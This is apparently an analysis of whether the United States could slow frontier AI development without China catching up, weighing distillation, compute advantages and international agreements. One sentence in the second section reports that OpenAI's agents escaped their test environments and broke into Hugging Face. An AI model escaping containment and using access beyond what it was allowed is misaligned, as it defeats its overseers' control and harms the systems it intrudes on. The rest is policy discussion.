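A leader that used a model only for its own research could speed up that research, which would raise *a* in RAND's equations. But the equations suggest that the leader would lose the customer revenue that helps pay for chips, along with anything it would have learned from customers' use of the model. Withholding the model would therefore suit a leader whose AI is already very good at AI research. It could be self-defeating if the leader's progress still depends on revenue.

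### If the leader slows down

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face. Amodei gave this as his second reason for slowing AI development, after the acceleration itself. He proposed first giving evaluators employee-like access inside each company, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger without the United States losing its lead.

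In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first. He proposed laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. He also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

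Whether the United States would lose its lead in a slowdown depends on where China's progress comes from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a LessWrong post of 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important number is the size of the gap if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own compute, talent and data, and a US-derived part, which comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as tools. They single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and because companies can act against it.

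It matters how much of China's progress comes from American work and how much is homegrown. Suppose China is six months behind and progressing as fast as the United States, and American companies then halve their speed. The part of China's progress that comes from American work also halves, while the homegrown part continues at the same speed.

| Share of Chinese progress derived from the US | Months until China draws level | Extra months gained for safety work |
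|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 |
| A quarter | 16 | 8 |
| Half | 24 | 12 |
| Three-quarters | 48 | 24 |

The last column doesn't depend on how much the leader slows down. It always equals

extra time = lag ÷ homegrown share

With a six-month lag, the United States could gain Amodei's extra year or two without falling behind only if between half and three-quarters of China's progress came from American work. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, and a lag that short would halve all the times in the table.

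If the United States slowed down and also cut off everything it supplies, China would keep only its homegrown progress. If China had been getting half its progress from American work, it would also slow to half speed and never catch up. But it would still benefit from chips already smuggled in and from the knowledge of researchers who had returned.

### Whether a follower would stall

Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the follower's progress is homegrown. American security agencies called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development, which implies that those companies would slow down a lot without newer American models to learn from. The follower would also no longer have the leader's results to show what is possible, so it would have to try many ideas that fail, with about a tenth of the leader's compute.

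*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) takes the opposite view, that China would catch up. Asia Society reports that the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the United States was tightening its chip controls. The second figure is lower than most estimates, and distillation may explain some of the narrowing, but a follower about to stall would probably not have closed the gap so quickly. Chinese labs also do original research, such as DeepSeek's work on the learning algorithm behind R1.

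The most likely outcome is somewhere in between. A follower six months behind has six months of the leader's known results to reproduce, so it could probably get close without much new help. Moving past the leader would be slower, because the follower would then have to explore on its own.

Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect China to win if the United States slows down misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the nonexistent Soviet missile lead that many Americans feared in the late 1950s.

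### Spending the lead and keeping the chips

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States could tolerate losing some or all of its research lead because it has a more important advantage, about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The United States could therefore slow down now and speed up again if China drew close.

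Chips not used for research could run AI workers. If the United States had nine units of compute for every one in China, and each country used half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Even if both countries' models were equally good, the United States could use far more of them in its economy and armed forces.

This argument would be weaker if China pooled its chips and American companies couldn't, which is one of the objections Parrack considers. At the end of 2025, a pooled Chinese project would have had about as much compute as OpenAI alone, so the American advantage would depend on several companies working together.

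Parrack also calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China could take most of it overnight by distilling models or stealing weights and methods. A slowdown would give labs time to improve their security. It might also delay them less than it seems, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

A slowdown would be most dangerous just before AI could automate research. If the leader stopped at that point, a follower six months behind that kept going would catch up in six months. If the follower's research then went ten times faster, it would make another six months' worth of progress at the present rate in 18 days, although a shortage of chips would slow it down. The leader would have to start automating its own research before then or have an agreement that stopped both sides.

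Partly for this reason, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks Amodei relies too little on international agreement. Lifland, whose AI Futures Project works on plans for slowing AI down, expects that making the risk very small would take many years, and the American lead is much shorter than that. By the formula above, a six-month lead would give the United States five years only if nine-tenths of China's progress came from American work. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, and the US government would try to slow China down.
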